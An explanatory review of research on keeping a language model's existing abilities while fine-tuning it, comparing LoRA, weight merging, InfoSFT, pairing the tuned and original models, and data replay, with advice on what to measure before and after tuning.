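A test of a method for preserving abilities has to measure both how much the model learned and how much it kept, because a developer can avoid every loss by leaving the model untuned. Thede and colleagues conclude from their tests of two common methods that adapting a model and preserving it involve a "no-free-lunch" trade-off, but other researchers report methods that do better at both.

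### Gain and retention

Let T be a model's score on what the training should teach, and R its average score on everything else. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the two quantities are

gain = T₁ − T₀

retention = R₁ − R₀

Retention is zero if the model has lost nothing on average, and negative if it has lost something.

A method may seem to preserve a model's other abilities only because it trains the model less, so researchers have to run each method with many settings and compare the losses at equal gains. Suppose method A raises the target score by 20 points and lowers other scores by 8, while method B raises the target score by 5 and lowers the others by 2. If method A would have lowered the other scores by only 1 point when stopped at a gain of 5, method B's smaller loss is due only to less training.

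### LoRA and merging with the starting model

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A lower rank therefore gives training less freedom to change the model.

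Model merging happens after training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before tuning and θ₁ for the weights after it, the simplest merged model has the weights

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where λ is between 0 and 1.

In the legal tuning by Thede and colleagues, a higher λ or a higher LoRA rank improved legal performance but increased the losses elsewhere. A higher learning rate with LoRA had the same effect. All six merging configurations the researchers tried on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

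These results show that both methods cause some loss of abilities, but not that the loss is as large as with full fine-tuning. The researchers ran full fine-tuning with only one configuration, so it is unclear how much it would have lost with smaller steps at the same legal score. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with standard fine-tuning in a deep network that learned up to six tasks in turn. At equal performance on new tasks, LoRA forgot less.

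Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the opposite. When they trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same small learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. The outcome also depends on the version of LoRA, since *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a better trade-off from adding a penalty.

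Merging has equally mixed results. Harmon and colleagues merged three specialized 7-billion-parameter models with the models they came from. For a code model and one of two reasoning models, mixing in even a small share of the earlier model's weights made performance worse, severely for the reasoning model. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but still got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They suggest that two models may be too few to merge, since earlier successes often combined eight or more, and that the models in each pair may have drifted unusually far apart.

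### Merged models that beat both parents

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports much better results from merging base models with their official tuned versions. The table shows some of its figures for Gemma 3 12B. Lower is better for calibration error, which is measured on the knowledge questions, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Weight on tuned model (λ) | Knowledge questions | Calibration error | Precise instructions | Hard mathematics | Avoiding toxic text |
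|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model scores higher on knowledge questions than either of the models it combines, and its calibration error is less than half the tuned model's. But it keeps only 37% of the improvement in following precise instructions, which was a large part of the tuning's purpose. At λ = 0.9, it keeps 98% of that improvement and regains 1.6 of the 2.5 points lost on knowledge questions.

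The last column shows a loss that does not appear in the other tests. Giving the base model a weight of just 0.1 lowers the toxicity score from 86.4 to 58.2. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than the base model. But in their results for Qwen2.5 7B, every merged model scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on this test.

The groups probably disagree about merging because they counted different things as the gain. Both Gemma models could answer many of the knowledge questions, so a blend could draw on both. Only the tuned model was good at following precise instructions, and that skill declined steadily as the tuned model's weight in the blend fell. Legal skill in the tests by Thede and colleagues also came mainly from the tuned model, so merging weakened it. Testing methods also differed. Hu and colleagues scored the knowledge questions from the probabilities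 the models gave to listed options, while Harmon and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, which gives a damaged model more chances to make mistakes.

Merging takes almost no computation but requires both sets of weights. Hu and colleagues tested general-purpose assistants, so their evidence is more relevant to broad instruction tuning than most, although those models had also been through later stages of post-training.

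### Giving most weight to tokens of middling confidence

A developer can also change the training loss. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an example answer is often one of several good ones. If an expert would write a token 60% of the time, training should raise its probability to 60%, not 100%. The ideal size of the update therefore depends on the gap between the expert's probability and the model's.

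Since nobody knows the expert's probability for each token, the researchers replace it with a constant, 0.93, based on how confident models typically are in their own correct answers. If q is the model's probability for the example token, InfoSFT multiplies that token's loss by

q × [logit(0.93) − logit(q)]

where logit(q) = ln[q / (1 − q)], and any negative result becomes zero. Standard SFT gives every token a weight of 1. InfoSFT gives a weight of 1.29 to a token with probability 0.5, 0.48 at 0.1, 0.07 at 0.01 and nothing above 0.93. It therefore skips what the model already knows and largely ignores what the model finds very surprising.

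The researchers prove that this rule beats standard SFT for a given amount of movement from the starting model, but the proof covers only a single idealized update. It also assumes that the model gives the example tokens probabilities below about 0.13, whereas the rule gives the most weight to tokens with probabilities of about 0.55. The evidence for InfoSFT is therefore mainly experimental.

To compare what a model gained with what it retained, they tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions with ten combinations of learning rate and training length, and on tool use with eight. They then tested it on programming, mathematics and following precise instructions. InfoSFT had the best overall trade-off on both tasks. Standard SFT improved tool use more, but it also weakened the other abilities more. In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on 100,000 worked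 solutions. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 52.8% to 53.4% with standard SFT and to 69.7% with InfoSFT.

InfoSFT did worse than standard SFT when the model had to learn an unfamiliar format. The researchers trained an already tuned Qwen model to write out long reasoning between special markers, which it had rarely produced before. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 16.3% to 20.0% after two passes of standard SFT but fell to 13.8% after InfoSFT. One pass of standard SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 20.8%.

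This weakness matters for the first round of instruction tuning, because a base model may give very little probability to the opening of a direct answer. InfoSFT needs only a one-line change to the loss, with no old data or second model at training time, but Sabbaghi and colleagues tested it only on narrow skills. LP-SFT, which preserves the base model's plausible alternatives, is better supported for instruction tuning because its developers used general instruction data. The researchers who rewrote answers to fit what the base model knew also used general instruction data.

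### Asking the original model to write the final answer

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave the damaged fine-tuned model as it is and use the original model alongside it. The fine-tuned model answers the request first. The original model then writes the final reply, given the request, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

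They tested 19 pairs of models: 8 tuned for mathematics, 8 for coding and 3 for estimating the nutrients in a meal. Tuning had lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary instruction tuning because all the training was narrow. It also gives equal weight to 11 measures, two of which come from the three nutrition models. Those models almost always replied in the wrong language to non-English descriptions and often invented nutrient values for requests unrelated to food. Without those two measures, the average loss is 23.7 points.

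The table shows some of the results. The nutrition error is in the units of the original test, and lower is better.

| Measure | Original model | Tuned model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Precise instructions, math models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Coding problems | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Precise instructions, coding models | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
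| Nutrition error, English | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Reply in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

On average, the combination kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the general abilities lost. A second attempt alone does not explain these results. The original model had a nutrition error of 36.6 when it received its own first answer instead, and the tuned model replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time when it received its own.

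However, a developer has to keep both models and run them one after the other for every request. The original model must also be able to follow the instruction it receives. An already tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often returned only a boxed number when the user had asked for a particular format, while a 32-billion-parameter version did so far less often. A base model would probably do even worse, so this method suits later specialization better than the step that first creates an assistant. Tang and colleagues did not test the method on broad instruction tuning.

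### Replaying earlier data

InstructGPT's PPO-ptx replayed pretraining text during reinforcement learning and recovered only part of the loss. Marek and colleagues found that the result depends on what the model has to do with the old material. They add a second term to the loss:

new-task loss + λ × replay loss

Here λ sets the strength of the protection. In one version, the replay loss trains the model to predict old text, as in pretraining. In the other, it is the KL divergence between the starting model's and the current model's predictions on that text, so the model only has to keep its predictions unchanged.

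They tested both on a tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, which they trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used Olmo 3's or had Llama generate text from only the marker that begins a text. Penalizing the KL divergence almost eliminated the losses on three tests of science and general knowledge, with either kind of text. Rewarding the model for predicting Olmo's text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because Llama also had to learn that unfamiliar text. A similar problem may help explain why adding general instruction data did not reliably reduce losses in Thede and colleagues' study.

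Even this protection has a limit. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then taught them Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens of English per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could not, apparently because it had little capacity left. Developers now often train small models on far more text than was once considered appropriate for their size, so those models may be harder to protect. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, and the Verilog test covers only one narrow skill.

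Replay can also improve the new skill. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on a small sample of FLAN's instruction data. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data to predict held-out examples equally well. (The main text gives this figure for FLAN, but a caption gives it for mathematics.) This is a rare test of replay on broad instruction data, but it measured only the new skill, so it provides no evidence about retention.

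If a share ρ of the training steps replays old material, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or a third more when ρ is a quarter. Kotha and Liang write that developers rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning, but some now do. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of part of its original post-training data and new examples that the model generated itself. Replay was possible because NVIDIA had released the original data.

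*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies the alternative of including the specialized data in pretraining from the start, which takes more compute. This helped no matter how much replay the researchers used later, so replay did not fully substitute for early exposure.

### What to measure before and after tuning

Since no method has protected every ability in broad instruction tuning, a developer has to find out what a particular training run changed. Thede and colleagues cover a wide range of abilities with about 19,300 test items and run each version three times, which also shows how much scores vary by chance. A sensible set of tests would include:

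- The new skill. For general instruction tuning, this means kinds of request that the training data leaves out.
- Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and several languages. Each version should get a prompt that suits it, and also the plain request that a user would type.
- Long conversations, tools and citations. After legal tuning, Llama models lost 16.6% of their score for keeping track of a conversation and Gemma models lost 10.2%, while all three model families became less accurate at citing sources.
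- Refusals and toxic output, which can get much worse while other scores hardly change.
- Calibration and the variety of repeated answers.
- Requests that need old and new abilities together. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0% on math problems with formatting rules, but the share of answers that obeyed the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

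The developer should compare the two versions question by question, as Harmon and colleagues do. It is worth trying several learning rates and training lengths, using one set of questions to choose among them and another for the final comparison. The developer should also decide how large a loss is acceptable in each area before seeing the results. Otherwise, a large gain in the new skill can tempt the developer to excuse a loss, such as weaker refusals, that they would have called unacceptable beforehand.
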